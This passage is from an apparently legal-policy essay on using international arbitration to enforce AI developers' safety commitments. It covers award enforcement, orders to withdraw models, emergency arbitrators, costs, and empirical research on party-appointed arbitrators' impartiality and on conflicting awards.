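A government could avoid the rule by putting the duty in a contract. Suppose Country B wants a developer to pay $50 million for releasing a model above the threshold. If Country B imposes a fine, Country A's courts would probably decline to collect it. If the developer has agreed in its licence to pay that sum and to arbitrate, Country B could take an arbitral award to Country A's courts, which could refuse to enforce it only on one of the seven grounds.

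The sum would still need a defensible link to the risk. ICCA describes two German cases about high contractual penalties. The court in Celle enforced a Russian award over the buyer's objection that the penalty was disproportionate. The court in Berlin refused to enforce part of another because its penalty of 0.5 percent a day came to 180 percent a year.

Private claimants gain less from the Convention, because residents who had suffered real losses could sue in their own courts and then seek to enforce the judgment in Country A. American courts regularly enforce foreign civil judgments for money.

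### Orders to halt a model or open it to inspection

Investor-state tribunals nearly always award money, and ICSID's founding treaty requires other countries to enforce only the financial part of an award. Money can compensate an investor who has lost a mine, but it is a poor remedy for the residents of Country B. Nobody has attacked their water supply yet, so they have almost no loss to claim for, and a payment would leave the model on sale. They need an order requiring the developer to withdraw it.

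The New York Convention covers more than awards of money. A tribunal can order a company to do something, or to stop, if the agreement and the law of the seat allow it. In England, for example, the Arbitration Act 1996 gives arbitrators the same power as a court to order a party to perform a contract, unless the contract concerns land. A safety agreement should expressly grant the power to make such orders, because otherwise the developer could argue that the arbitrators had exceeded their authority.

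If the developer ignored the order, the tribunal could not send in bailiffs or jail anyone. The winner would have to ask a court to turn the award into a judgment, and disobeying that judgment could be contempt of court. Some countries, including the Netherlands, also let arbitrators impose a financial penalty for each day of disobedience.

The wording of an order would strongly affect how easily compliance could be checked. Anyone with an account could check whether a developer had obeyed an order not to offer a model in Country B, but an order to maintain adequate safeguards would need continuing supervision, which courts are reluctant to provide. In *Co-operative Insurance v. Argyll Stores* (1997), the House of Lords refused to order a supermarket to stay open until its lease ended, partly because a court would have had to rule repeatedly on whether it was complying. An arbitral tribunal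 is worse placed to supervise than a court because it dissolves after its final award. The agreement could name the outside testing firm as a monitor and have it report to the claimants.

An order for access might be the most useful one early in the case. An expert appointed by the tribunal could rerun the 50 simulated attacks with and without the extra tools the developer objects to, which might settle the main factual dispute within weeks.

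### Releases that nobody can undo

In the deployment case, the developer can withdraw the model only because it has not published the weights, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with the weights and suitable computers can run the model. In February 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers. About a week later somebody posted them on 4chan, and they kept circulating even though Meta asked websites to remove them.

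An order is far more useful before an open-weight release like that than after it. Afterwards, a tribunal could still stop the developer from distributing more copies, make it pay for better defences at power and water companies, or hold it to its promise for the next model. But it could not order the people who already had copies to delete them, because they never agreed to arbitrate, and they could easily train away many of the safeguards.

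Withdrawing a model from the developer's own servers is not a complete remedy either, because users would keep any attack plans it had already written for them.

### Urgent orders

Under the UNCITRAL rules, a tribunal can order interim measures before its final award, such as restoring the earlier situation, preventing imminent harm or preserving evidence. The claimant must show that it is likely to suffer harm that damages could not adequately repair, that this harm substantially outweighs the harm the measure would cause the other side, and that its claim has a reasonable chance of success. Residents could probably meet this test more easily than a rival developer, which would mostly lose sales.

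The claimant also risks having to pay for the losses it caused if the tribunal later decides that it should not have granted the order. Compensating a developer for a few months' lost revenue from a leading model would ruin almost any group of residents, so the licence would have to cap or exclude this liability.

The Convention helps much less with interim orders. ICCA argues that they are not awards, because the tribunal can reopen them, but acknowledges that some courts disagree. In 2013, a federal court in New York confirmed an interim order soon after an emergency arbitrator issued it. The order required Yahoo to keep moving its search advertising in Taiwan and Hong Kong to Microsoft's system.

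In 2006 UNCITRAL amended its model arbitration law, a template for national laws, so that courts would enforce a tribunal's interim measures regardless of the country in which they were issued. UNCITRAL (2026) lists Japan, Australia, Ireland and New Zealand among the countries that have adopted the amended version, but the United States has not adopted it at federal level.

A party can ignore a tribunal's order if no court is willing to enforce it. In February 2012 an ad hoc tribunal in an investor-state case ordered Ecuador to suspend enforcement of a multibillion-dollar pollution judgment against Chevron. An Ecuadorian appeal court declined to comply, and a year later the tribunal could only declare that Ecuador had breached the order. A company is easier to compel than a state, but only if a court with power over the company agrees to help.

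An interim order also needs a tribunal, which may take months to form. Many arbitral institutions therefore appoint an emergency arbitrator to decide urgent requests in the meantime. The Stockholm Chamber of Commerce aims to appoint one within 24 hours and requires a decision within five days after the arbitrator receives the case. The UNCITRAL rules have no such procedure, and a purely ad hoc case has no institution to provide one. The parties could ask an institution to appoint an emergency arbitrator, but they would have to agree on this in advance.

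Even a fast order may not prevent the outcome it was meant to stop. In October 2020 an emergency arbitrator barred Future Retail, an Indian supermarket chain in which Amazon had an indirect interest, from selling its shops to Reliance. India's Supreme Court held in August 2021 that the order was enforceable. Litigation continued, and in early 2022 Reliance took over hundreds of the shops through their leases.

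The UNCITRAL rules also allow claimants to go straight to a court without giving up the arbitration, and a judge can sometimes stop a release within days. A court order may also cover the cloud companies hosting the model, which a tribunal cannot bind. The arbitration agreement would still matter, because without it the residents would have no right to enforce the promise the judge is protecting. But in the most urgent cases, a public court would do much of the practical work.

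### Length and cost

Treaty cases take 3.74 years on average, which would be far too slow for a dispute over a single model. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May, Opus 4.1 in August and Opus 4.5 in November, at intervals of 75 and 111 days. OpenAI released GPT-5.1 97 days after GPT-5, and GPT-5.2 29 days after that. The pace has not slowed in 2026. By the time an ordinary tribunal ruled on one model, the developer would have replaced it many times. An order would therefore have to cover any model that completes more than 10 of the 50 attacks, not just the one named in the claim.

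Expedited rules are much quicker. UNCITRAL's 2021 version normally gives the case to one arbitrator, who must issue an award within six months of appointment and can extend that to nine in exceptional circumstances. The deadlines in ICSID's 2022 version add up to a little over a year from the first procedural meeting. Both sides have to agree to use these rules, so a licence should include them from the start, because a developer with a losing case has no reason to agree later.

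Cost would be a problem even in a quick case. A 2021 study by the British Institute of International and Comparative Law and the law firm Allen & Overy found that an average case cost investors about $6.4 million and states about $4.7 million. The Yukos tribunal ordered Russia to pay $60 million towards the shareholders' legal fees. *Rules for the Rogue* (Moloo, 2026) defends arbitration as a way to enforce promises across borders, but warns that it cannot be so long and expensive that it is effectively unavailable. The warning carries some weight because Moloo represents clients in these disputes.

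A safety claim with one arbitrator and one main question of fact should cost far less than a dispute over an oil company, but most residents still could not afford it. Outside investors would be unlikely to fund it, because they take a share of the damages and an order to withdraw a model brings in no money.

### From notice to an enforceable order

In this example, the residents' notice reaches the developer on 15 March 2027, the day of the release. The licence already names an appointing authority, and the developer stalls. Under the ordinary UNCITRAL rules, the developer lets its 30 days for choosing an arbitrator run out, and the appointing authority takes another ten days to choose one. Failed talks over a chair could then take 30 days and the authority's list procedure perhaps 25 more, so the tribunal would be complete on day 95. The developer's response to a request for interim measures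 and the tribunal's decision could take another 25 days, which would put the decision on day 120.

The table compares this with two faster routes. It allows 30 days in each for a court in Country A to back the order, though the actual time could be much shorter or longer.

| Route | Arbitrators in place | Order to halt | Court backs the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary UNCITRAL rules | Day 95 (18 June) | Day 120 (13 July) | Day 150 (12 August) |
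| UNCITRAL expedited rules | Day 40 (24 April) | Day 60 (14 May) | Day 90 (13 June) |
| Emergency arbitrator on Stockholm's terms | Day 2 (17 March) | Day 7 (22 March) | Day 37 (21 April) |

Only the emergency route is fast enough to keep up with the developers. Under Stockholm's rules, however, an emergency decision lapses unless a full tribunal has the case within 90 days. An order made on day 7 would expire on day 97, two days after the tribunal would be formed under the ordinary rules if the developer stalled. One well-timed challenge to an arbitrator could use up those two days. A licence that adopted the emergency procedure should therefore extend the 90-day limit or combine the procedure with expedited rules.

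The residents would do better to start earlier. The testing firm reported its result on 1 March, two weeks before the release. If the licence required publication of the result and allowed a claim as soon as a test crossed the threshold, an emergency arbitrator could rule by about 8 March. The model would still be unreleased, so the order would prevent the harm even if the developer planned to publish the weights. The residents would need lawyers and money ready beforehand, since they could not arrange both in a week.

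### When everything is in one country

The Convention is most valuable when a loser has property in many countries, because the winner can choose where to collect, as the Yukos shareholders have done by pursuing Russian assets in several countries. Frontier developers' assets are less scattered. All six companies behind the White House accord are American, and the research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing power in the AI clusters it could identify, with about 15 percent in China. A French court could seize a developer's bank account in France, but it would struggle to shut down a server in Texas.

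An order to halt a model everywhere therefore depends much more on Country A's courts than on those of the other 171 countries. The Convention still matters to the residents of Country B because it requires Country A's courts to hear their request. But if those courts refused, the residents could not get a worldwide halt anywhere else, because courts in other countries could only collect money or stop sales locally.

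Enforcement might also be slow. A court can postpone it while the loser challenges the award at the seat, and American courts paused the Yukos shareholders' case for years on this basis. The court can order the loser to provide security in the meantime, which protects a claim for money but doesn't help people who want a model switched off.

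## Whether arbitrators chosen by the parties are impartial

In the deployment case, the developer would normally choose one of the three arbitrators. This looks like an obvious flaw to an outsider, but many arbitration lawyers consider it one of arbitration's main attractions.

Critics of party appointment tend to conflate three claims: that parties pick people who already lean their way, that arbitrators come to favour a party because it appointed them, and that the prospect of future appointments influences how arbitrators vote. Any of these could be true without the others, and they need different remedies. For example, hiding from arbitrators which party appointed them might weaken their loyalty to that party, but it would not remove a sympathetic arbitrator whom the party had already picked.

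Researchers disagree about all three. Rogers observed in *The Politics of International Investment Arbitrators* (2014) that every theory about what sways arbitrators seems to have "an equal and opposite hypothesis". She also warned that people who study investment arbitrators often have ties to the field or a reform to promote.

### How parties choose

The appointment records of the busiest arbitrators are strong evidence of selection. Behn, Langford and Létourneau-Tremblay (2020), in *Empirical Perspectives on Investment Arbitration*, reproduce the counts from the database of 1,039 proceedings described earlier. States had appointed Brigitte Stern of France 82 times, and investors had appointed her once. Investors had appointed the American Charles Brower 50 times, and states had never appointed him. Others had mixed records, such as Albert Jan van den Berg of the Netherlands, who had 16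 appointments from investors and 12 from states, and had chaired 15 tribunals.

Parties with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake evidently think it matters who decides. That does not mean Stern or Brower judged unfairly. A lawyer may sincerely believe that investment treaties protect investors broadly, and investors may appoint that lawyer for this reason. But a party gains an advantage by choosing an arbitrator whose known view of the law favors it, even if the arbitrator is honest.

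The pool of arbitrators is also small. The law professor Sergio Puig treated all appointments at ICSID from 1972 to 2014 as a social network and found a core of about 25 "power brokers". Langford and colleagues roughly doubled the sample by adding cases outside ICSID, included lawyers, expert witnesses and tribunal secretaries, and gave more weight to presiding arbitrators than Puig had. They found a somewhat different core group that was just as tight. One tribunal secretary who had never sat as an arbitrator ranked twentieth among the 3,910 people they studied.

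Behn and colleagues report that the top 25 arbitrators held nearly half of all appointments. But the counts they print for those arbitrators add up to 943, or about 30 percent of the seats if all 1,039 proceedings had three arbitrators. Even 30 percent is a high share for 25 people. Newcomers receive only about 11 percent of appointments in a typical year, because parties prefer arbitrators with a record they can study.

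The choice of the presiding arbitrator, or chair, probably matters most, because the chair would decide every case if the two party-appointed arbitrators always backed their own side. *Winning or losing in investor-to-state dispute resolution* (Donaubauer, Neumayer and Nunnenkamp, 2018) therefore scored chairs by the number of times investors had previously appointed them, minus the number of times states had. On the counts above, Yves Fortier, who chaired the Yukos tribunal, would score 23, with 25 appointments from investors and two from states. Investors were more likely to win when the chair had a higher score, and also when the state's own appointee did.

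This evidence is observational, so it cannot show why such chairs favour investors. They may hold pro-investor views, hope for more work from investors, or sit in cases where the investor's claim was stronger. Donaubauer and colleagues recommend drawing chairs from people who have not mostly worked for one side, which seems sensible whichever explanation is right.

### Whether appointment creates loyalty

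In real cases, it is hard to tell whether arbitrators are loyal to the party that appointed them or were chosen because they already favoured its side, since investors and states appoint different arbitrators. Puig and the political scientist Anton Strezhnev used an experiment to separate the two. They described an invented dispute to international arbitrators and asked how the parties should split the costs of the case. They randomly told some participants that a particular party had appointed them, and others that the appointment was blind, meaning that they did not know who had chosen them.

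Participants who believed a party had appointed them were about 20 percentage points more likely to make the other side pay, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Blind Appointments and International Arbitrators*, a summary by Puig based on 266 responses. The published analysis covers 257 arbitrators. Participants were randomly assigned the version they read, so selection cannot explain the gap.

Rogers (2023), in *Reconceptualizing the Party-Appointed Arbitrator and the Meaning of Impartiality*, doubts how far this carries over to real cases. Susan Franck, who also runs experiments on arbitrators, points out that answering a survey for half an hour is very different from working on a case for two or three years. Other pressures may also offset arbitrators' loyalty to the party that appointed them. In another study, Puig and Strezhnev found that arbitrators were more generous to the weaker party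 when it won, which they called the "David effect". Residents suing a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would presumably be the weaker party.

The experiment is still the best evidence of loyalty, because it showed an effect even though the participants had no fee or reputation at stake. Its result probably applies more to matters of discretion than to clear questions of law or fact. An arbitrator could not easily deny that the model completed 17 of the 50 attacks, but whether the testers' extra tools made the test unfair is more a matter of judgement, and a modest leaning could decide it.

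An appointing party may also apply pressure directly. In *Loewen v. United States*, a Canadian company used the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) to challenge a $500 million judgment by a Mississippi court. After the United States won, the arbitrator it had appointed said publicly that American officials had told him beforehand that losing the case could mean losing NAFTA. In recordings from a boundary arbitration between Croatia and Slovenia, the Slovenian arbitrator appeared to discuss the tribunal's secret deliberations with his own government's representative. Both cases came to light only because somebody talked or made a recording, so others may have gone undetected, though defenders of party appointment may be right that such misconduct is isolated.

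### Dissents

Puig estimates that an ICSID arbitrator earned about $200,000 a case on average, and some other venues paid about twice as much. That gives arbitrators a good reason to want another appointment. But tribunals deliberate in private, and an arbitrator's own view usually becomes visible only in a separate opinion, so most research on arbitrators' careers is about dissents.

Van den Berg, one of the busiest arbitrators, surveyed about 150 investment awards and decisions. A party-appointed arbitrator dissented in 34 of them, and every one of those dissenters had been appointed by the side that lost. He defended the survey against Brower's criticisms in *Charles Brower's problem with 100 per cent* (van den Berg, 2015), where he compared the 22 percent rate of dissent with about 8 percent in commercial arbitration. He feared that parties had come to expect a "mandatory dissent" from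 their appointee when they lost.

Later counts show a weaker pattern. Behn and colleagues cite a study in which the losing party's appointee wrote about 73 percent of dissents, the winning party's appointee 24 percent and the chair 3 percent. Using a larger dataset, Peinhardt and Miller (2026) found in *Dissenting for career advancement* that 70 percent of first dissents by investors' appointees favoured investors, and 76 percent of those by states' appointees favoured states.

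Rogers objects that van den Berg and Puig both counted every separate opinion as a dissent. In *Wena Hotels v. Egypt*, Egypt's appointee agreed with the entire award, except that he was not persuaded that interest should compound quarterly. Puig himself coded 19 of the 54 separate opinions in his sample as not clearly favouring anyone. A losing party may find a narrow opinion like the one in *Wena* reassuring, because it shows that the party's appointee was paying attention and still thought the party should lose.

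Van den Berg replies that arbitrators who disagree about something so minor should join the majority. He also asks why, if the dissents were harmless, nobody appointed by a winning party ever wrote one. But selection alone could produce most of this pattern. If each side appoints somebody who already sees the law its way, the loser's appointee will usually be the one who disagrees, even without hoping to be appointed again.

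### Unanimous awards

The strongest evidence against crude partisanship is that most tribunals decide unanimously. The rate was 78 percent in van den Berg's sample and about 84 percent in Puig's, and Peinhardt and Miller put it at 86 percent. Rogers argues that if arbitrators simply served whoever appointed them, the loser's appointee would dissent in nearly every case. She finds this much agreement surprising in disputes with large stakes, vague legal standards and no binding precedent.

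Unanimity is weaker evidence against subtler influence. An arbitrator who is going to be outvoted may sign the award in return for lower damages, which might serve the losing party better than a dissent. Arbitrators also depend on one another for future work, since party-appointed arbitrators often choose the chair, so some may join a unanimous award to avoid a quarrel.

### What dissent does to a career

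Peinhardt and Miller followed 472 arbitrators through cases decided between 1993 and 2022, covering 4,472 appointments in six roles: presiding arbitrator, arbitrator for either side, lawyer for either side, and expert witness. They compared the roles arbitrators filled after their first dissent with the other appointments. They looked only at first dissents because most arbitrators never dissent, most dissenters do so once, and Brower, who dissented ten times, would have distorted the results.

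| Role | Change in likelihood after a first dissent (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Arbitrator appointed by the state | +28 |
| Arbitrator appointed by the investor | +11 |
| Presiding arbitrator | −17 |
| Lawyer for the investor | −10 |
| Lawyer for the state | −8 |
| Expert witness | −4 |

Dissenting in favour of investors was associated with a 19-point rise in the likelihood of serving as an investor's arbitrator, and dissenting in favour of states with a 27-point rise in the likelihood of serving as a state's. Peinhardt and Miller conclude that dissents signal partisanship to future clients but somewhat harm the rest of an arbitrator's career.

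The figures are weaker evidence of partiality than they look. The statistical model sorts appointments that took place into roles, so the six changes add up to zero and cannot show that dissenters received more work in total. The comparison is also partly between different kinds of people, since those who usually chair tribunals have far fewer occasions to dissent than those who usually sit for one side. The model controls for gender, professional background and home country, but not for the roles a person had usually filled before. Peinhardt and Miller acknowledge that their results are correlations, and that Brower's and Stern's leanings were probably well known before either dissented.

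Strezhnev had earlier found that dissenters in ICSID cases were less likely to chair later tribunals but no more or less likely to receive party appointments. Both studies suggest that dissent reduces an arbitrator's chances of becoming chair, which gives anyone who wants that role a reason to seem moderate. Their findings differ on whether the parties reward dissent.

### Evidence that repeat arbitrators are fair

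Kapeliuk (2010), in *The Repeat Appointment Factor*, tested whether arbitrators who depend on repeat work favour investors or make compromise awards to please everyone. She identified 26 people with at least four appointments in ICSID cases registered from 1994 and concluded by September 2009. They were 15 percent of the arbitrators, but at least one of them sat in 80 percent of the cases that had a tribunal.

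Kapeliuk then examined all 43 public awards on the merits from those cases. Investors recovered nothing in 26 of them and everything they claimed in three. Only one award fell between 40 and 60 percent of the claim. This is good evidence that the tribunals neither habitually compromised nor generally favoured investors, although she did not compare these awards with those of less experienced arbitrators.

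The study is much less informative about whether arbitrators favor the party that appointed them. Tribunals that included a repeat arbitrator appointed by the investor dismissed the whole claim in 44 percent of cases, against 58 percent when the state had appointed the repeat arbitrator. Critics would expect a gap in this direction, but it rests on 16 and 19 appointments, so it could easily be chance. Kapeliuk also measured what the tribunal awarded, not how each member voted, so her data don't distinguish arbitrators who won the argument inside the tribunal from those who lost it. In a later study of 56 awards, she again found that repeat arbitrators did not side with the party that appointed them.

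According to Peinhardt and Miller, Weijia Rao found in *Are Arbitrators Biased in ICSID Arbitration?* (2021) that arbitrators tend to vote against their existing reputations, perhaps to appear more neutral. Peinhardt and Miller say that further research should reconcile this with their own results. The two findings may describe different groups of arbitrators, since those who hope to chair tribunals have reason to vote unexpectedly at times, while those content with party appointments have reason to be predictable.

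### Double hatting

Arbitrators can also have an interest in a legal question because of their other work. Some sit as arbitrators in one case while acting as lawyers or experts in another, a practice called double hatting. If both cases raise the same question, their award in the first could help their client in the second.

Behn and colleagues, following up the study by Langford's team, report that in 47 percent of investor-state cases (509), at least one arbitrator was acting at the same time as a lawyer in another such case. In 190 of those cases, lawyers appearing before the tribunal were also sitting as arbitrators elsewhere. The share is high because a few very busy arbitrators do this, not because most do. Langford and colleagues scored people by how many years they held both roles. The French lawyer Emmanuel Gaillard scored highest, having held both every year from 1998 to 2017.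 Among the 25 people with the highest scores, the practice had declined only slightly since 2005.

Gaillard's work also led to the best-known court ruling on the subject. He was an arbitrator in a Malaysian telecoms company's claim against Ghana, which relied on an earlier award in favour of Morocco. He was also a lawyer for the company that had lost to Morocco and was trying to have that award annulled. In 2004 a Dutch court told him to choose between the two roles, and he gave up the annulment case.

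Defenders of double hatting, in which a lawyer works as both arbitrator and counsel, say that lawyers cannot be expected to give up their practice before they have enough work as arbitrators. That is reasonable for a first or second appointment, but it does not fit the data. Roberts's *A Possible Approach to Transitional Double Hatting in Investor-State Arbitration* notes that Langford and his co-authors concluded that double hatting was "more a norm than transition". This does not prove that double hatting has changed an award, which would be very hard to prove. In a dispute over safety obligations, though, an arbitrator who was also advising another developer on the same release threshold would have an obvious interest in how the tribunal interpreted it.

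### When the defendant is the regular customer

In investor-state arbitration only investors can start cases, so critics worry that arbitrators favour investors to get more work. In the deployment case the residents would probably claim only once, while the developer might face claims from many countries over many models. Arbitrators hoping for more work would therefore have more reason to favour the developer.

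American employment arbitration is closer to this situation. Many employers require their staff to arbitrate disputes, so a large company may appear many times against workers who each appear once. Alexander Colvin's *An Empirical Study of Employment Arbitration* (2011) covered 3,945 such cases that the American Arbitration Association administered between 2003 and 2007. Arbitrators decided 1,213 of them after a hearing, and employees won 21.4 percent of those. Employees won less often, and received less money, when the employer had several cases. They did worse still when the same employer had appeared before the same arbitrator more than once.

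*The Arbitration Epidemic* (Stone and Colvin, 2015) reports that employees had a 17.9 percent chance of winning when their employer first appeared before an arbitrator. After 25 cases between the same employer and arbitrator, the chance was 4.5 percent.

A large employer might win more often because it can afford better lawyers and may settle the strongest claims against it before a hearing. But those advantages would apply before any arbitrator, so they do not easily explain why it does better before one it has used previously. Arbitrators might be favouring an employer that brings them repeat work. The employer might also be choosing arbitrators who have ruled for it before, which could produce the same pattern without any arbitrator changing how they decide cases.

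### What the developer knows and the residents do not

A party that arbitrates often can gain an advantage from it even if every arbitrator is fair. Suppose that ten people decide safety claims, each sitting alone. Each is equally likely to be strict, finding a breach in 70 percent of close cases, or lenient, finding one in 30 percent. The developer has already had four close cases before each arbitrator. The awards are confidential and the residents have never brought a claim, so they, unlike the developer, have not seen how any of the arbitrators decide.

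The developer can use these results to estimate whether each arbitrator is lenient or strict. A lenient arbitrator has a 0.7⁴ chance, or about 24 percent, of ruling for the developer in all four cases. A strict one has a 0.3⁴ chance, or about 0.8 percent. An arbitrator who ruled for the developer all four times is therefore lenient with probability 0.24 ÷ (0.24 + 0.008), or about 97 percent.

| Rulings for the developer in four cases | Chance that the arbitrator is lenient |
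|---|---|
| 4 | 97% |
| 3 | 84% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 0 | 3% |

An appointing authority now sends both sides three of the ten names. In a simplified version of the UNCITRAL list procedure, each side strikes out one name, and if two remain, the authority picks one at random. The developer strikes the arbitrator who has ruled for it least often. The residents have no records to consult, so they might as well strike a name at random.

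If neither side knew anything, the residents would have a 50 percent chance of winning a close case. If only the developer has its records, their chance falls to about 44 percent, and it would return to 50 percent if they had the same records. The developer would therefore avoid five or six findings of breach in every hundred close cases, even though no arbitrator treated it differently from the residents.

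Investors often appear only once too, but they hire law firms that appear regularly. Langford and colleagues call these lawyers the key gatekeepers in choosing arbitrators. A specialist firm that represented many groups of residents could close most of the gap in the same way, if somebody paid it. Publishing every award would also help a lot, because residents could then look up how arbitrators had decided past cases.

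### Technical experts

A safety tribunal would want at least one member, or an expert adviser, who understands how people test frontier models. Few people do, and even fewer also have experience of arbitration. If a handful of developers faced many tribunals, the same few people would be chosen repeatedly.

Many of these specialists also depend on the companies. Some work for developers, have done so in the past, or hope to. Others run independent tests but need the developer's permission to examine an unreleased model. In March 2024 more than 100 researchers signed an open letter asking AI companies to protect independent testers, because the companies' terms allow suspending the accounts of people who probe models for flaws.

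Financial ties are not always obvious either. Epoch AI, whose estimates of computing power appear above, built a mathematics benchmark called FrontierMath with funding from OpenAI, which also had access to most of the problems. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of OpenAI's role only after the company publicised its model's score. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open. Epoch may well have done the work impartially, but a party opposing OpenAI in arbitration would want to know about the funding.

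A testing firm that rules against one developer might lose access to that developer's next model, and possibly to other developers' models. This dependence on access differs from an arbitrator's hope of reappointment, and it could influence the firm's ruling without any pressure from the party that appointed it. Academics with no industry funding and staff from government laboratories would be more independent, although they may know less about the newest systems.

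### The case for party appointment

Most defenders of party appointment say that the parties want it. In a 2017 survey by the law firm Berwin Leighton Paisner, 79 percent of respondents said that party appointment gave parties more confidence in the process. Only 7 percent had a lot of confidence in the appointments institutions make. Rogers, who supports party appointment, finds the parties' preference an inadequate argument because it ignores whether anyone else has confidence in the process. In disputes over safety duties, that includes the people the duties are meant to protect.

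Maria Laura Marceddu and Pietro Ortolani tried to measure that wider confidence, and found that people thought better of adjudicators who had secure posts and owed nothing to the parties. But they deliberately recruited respondents from circles critical of investor-state arbitration. Rogers points out that they also contrasted a "temporary" body for investment disputes with an international court for human rights, so respondents may have been reacting to the subject as much as to the method of appointment.

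Rogers's own defence of party-appointed arbitrators starts from the idea that every decision-maker is biased in some way. Three arbitrators from the same small profession may agree too quickly because they value consensus and share assumptions, a problem psychologists call groupthink. One remedy is to make a member of the group a devil's advocate, who challenges whatever the others are settling on. Rogers argues that party-appointed arbitrators already do this, because each makes sure that the tribunal understands one side's case and the two offset each other.

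This argument is somewhat persuasive in the deployment case. A chair with a background in commercial law might accept the developer's explanation that the testers' extra tools invalidated the result, simply because it came from impressive engineers. An arbitrator chosen by the residents would be more likely to insist on rerunning the test without the tools.

But the two party-appointed arbitrators can balance each other only if both sides choose equally well. The developer would know which arbitrators had been sceptical of test results in earlier cases. The residents might appoint somebody distinguished who had never seen such a test. The expedited rules normally provide for a single arbitrator, so there would be no second arbitrator to balance the first.

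### Blind appointment

Under blind appointment, each side would still choose an arbitrator, but a neutral body would send the invitation without revealing which side had made the choice. Puig proposes this based on his experiment with Strezhnev. It directly targets arbitrators' loyalty to the side that appointed them, and it should also weaken career incentives, since arbitrators cannot easily please an appointing party they cannot identify.

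Blind appointment would not stop parties from choosing the most sympathetic person available, and the developer would keep the advantage of its records. Some arbitrators would also guess which side had appointed them. States had made 82 of Stern's 83 party appointments, so she would have little doubt which side had chosen her.

It would also require parties to stop contacting candidates before the appointment. Two-thirds of respondents to a 2010 survey had taken part in interviews with prospective arbitrators, and only 12 percent thought them inappropriate. Lawyers who use these interviews would probably resist giving them up.

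### Neutral rosters

The more radical solution is to take the choice away from the parties. Van den Berg favours a list procedure, and the Dutch government's model investment treaty of 2019 leaves all appointments to an independent authority. This would remove most of the selection problem, and arbitrators would no longer have to please a party to get their next appointment. But they would then depend on the appointing authority, which would have to be independent of the developer and of any government reluctant to see the developer lose.

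Letting the parties strike names from a list can still favor the developer, as it did in the example above, where the developer knew which name to strike. American employment arbitration also commonly uses such lists, so Colvin's findings are a reason for caution about them. Drawing arbitrators at random from the roster, with strikes allowed only for conflicts of interest, would remove the developer's advantage.

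Who writes the list of arbitrators also matters. In the *Pechstein* case discussed earlier, athletes had to choose from a closed list at the Court of Arbitration for Sport, and sports bodies had considerable influence over who was on it. The European Court of Human Rights acknowledged this influence but decided, by five votes to two, that it did not make the arbitrators partial. A list that developers helped write might pass the same legal test, but residents would have good reason to distrust it.

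In the deployment case, Country B could therefore have an independent body draw up the roster before it granted any licences. The published roster could include model testers and power engineers as well as lawyers, and list each member's past employers, clients and research funding. If the parties still appointed their own arbitrators, the chair could at least be chosen at random.

### The 2023 code of conduct

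In 2023 UNCITRAL adopted a code of conduct for arbitrators in investor-state cases. Unless the parties agree otherwise, a serving arbitrator may not act as a lawyer or expert witness in another case involving the same government measures, the same or related parties, or the same provisions of the same treaty. Some of these limits last for up to three years after the case ends. Arbitrators must also disclose their appointments and their financial and professional ties to the parties over the previous five years.

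The code would have caught the most obvious conflicts, but it falls well short of a ban on double hatting, and it applies only where a treaty or the parties adopt it. The trade agreement between Canada and the European Union is stricter, because it bars members of its investment tribunal from acting as counsel in any investment dispute. Langford and colleagues argued in 2017 that most of the criticism would disappear if 10 to 15 people stopped double hatting, which suggests that a full ban would cause little practical difficulty.

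The code does little about the repeat-player problem, because it requires arbitrators to disclose repeated appointments by the same developer but does not limit them. It also does not cover technical experts whom the parties call as witnesses. A safety licence could adapt the code by limiting how often one person may arbitrate the same developer's cases, and by requiring expert witnesses to disclose research grants, shareholdings and access to unreleased models.

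Disclosure also achieves little if nobody acts on it. Behn and colleagues report that parties in ICSID cases challenged arbitrators 121 times between 1982 and 2017, and that 95 percent of those challenges failed. At ICSID, the other members of the tribunal normally decide a challenge, and they may be reluctant to remove a colleague. In investor-state cases under the UNCITRAL rules, where an appointing authority decides, 74 percent failed. Some arbitrators stepped down anyway, so challenges achieved their aim more often than these figures suggest.

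Challenging an arbitrator also takes time, and in the deployment case it could delay the full tribunal until an emergency order had lapsed. Checking for conflicts when people join the roster, before a dispute begins, would be much safer.

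## Conflicting awards and the case for a permanent court

Two impartial tribunals can still disagree. In the deployment case, residents of Country A and residents of Country B might bring separate claims over the same model, and the second tribunal would not have to follow the first tribunal's decision.

Behn and colleagues use the OECD's definition of consistency, under which tribunals resolve "the same or similar questions in similar fashion in successive cases". Tribunals can be inconsistent by reaching opposite results on the same events or by giving the same rule different meanings. Applying one rule in the same way to different facts is consistent, even if the results differ. If one model completes 17 of the 50 simulated attacks and another completes nine, the tribunal in the first case should find a breach and the tribunal in the second should not. Differently worded promises can also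 justify different rulings, and UNCITRAL has therefore said that the aim should be predictability and correctness, not uniformity.

### One television station, two awards

In 1993 the Czech broadcasting regulator, the Media Council, licensed the company CET 21 to run the country's first nationwide private television channel. The American businessman Ronald Lauder invested through another company, ČNTS, which operated the channel under an exclusive arrangement with CET 21. In 1996 the Council pressed the two companies to rewrite that arrangement, and the new terms weakened ČNTS's rights. In 1999 the Council wrote in a letter that such arrangements should not be exclusive. A few months later CET 21 ended its arrangement with ČNTS, and Lauder's investment lost most of its value.

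Lauder brought a claim in his own name under the treaty between the United States and the Czech Republic. CME, a Dutch company he controlled, brought another under the Dutch–Czech treaty. Both were ad hoc cases under the UNCITRAL rules, one seated in London and the other in Stockholm. The Czech government refused to let the same arbitrators hear both.

On 3 September 2001, the London tribunal in *Lauder v. Czech Republic* found that the government had breached the treaty once, in 1993, but that CET 21 had caused the loss, so Lauder received nothing. Ten days later, a majority of the Stockholm tribunal in *CME v. Czech Republic* found that the Council's pressure in 1996 had stripped ČNTS of its legal protection, and that the government was therefore responsible for what CET 21 did in 1999. In 2003 the tribunal awarded CME about $270 million plus interest. The Czech government argued that the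 London award had already settled the matter, but the argument failed because the claimants and the treaties were formally different.

The tribunals disagreed mainly about who had caused the loss, and reasonable people can differ on that. The problem is that Lauder's side got two attempts. A claimant with an even chance in each of two independent cases has a 75 percent chance of winning at least one. Many newer treaties try to prevent such repeat attempts by requiring investors to drop parallel claims.

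### Argentina's defence of necessity

At the end of 2001 Argentina's economy collapsed. The government abandoned the peso's fixed exchange rate with the dollar and stopped gas companies from charging tariffs calculated in dollars. American investors in those companies claimed that this broke promises made to them in the 1990s. Argentina replied that it had acted out of necessity.

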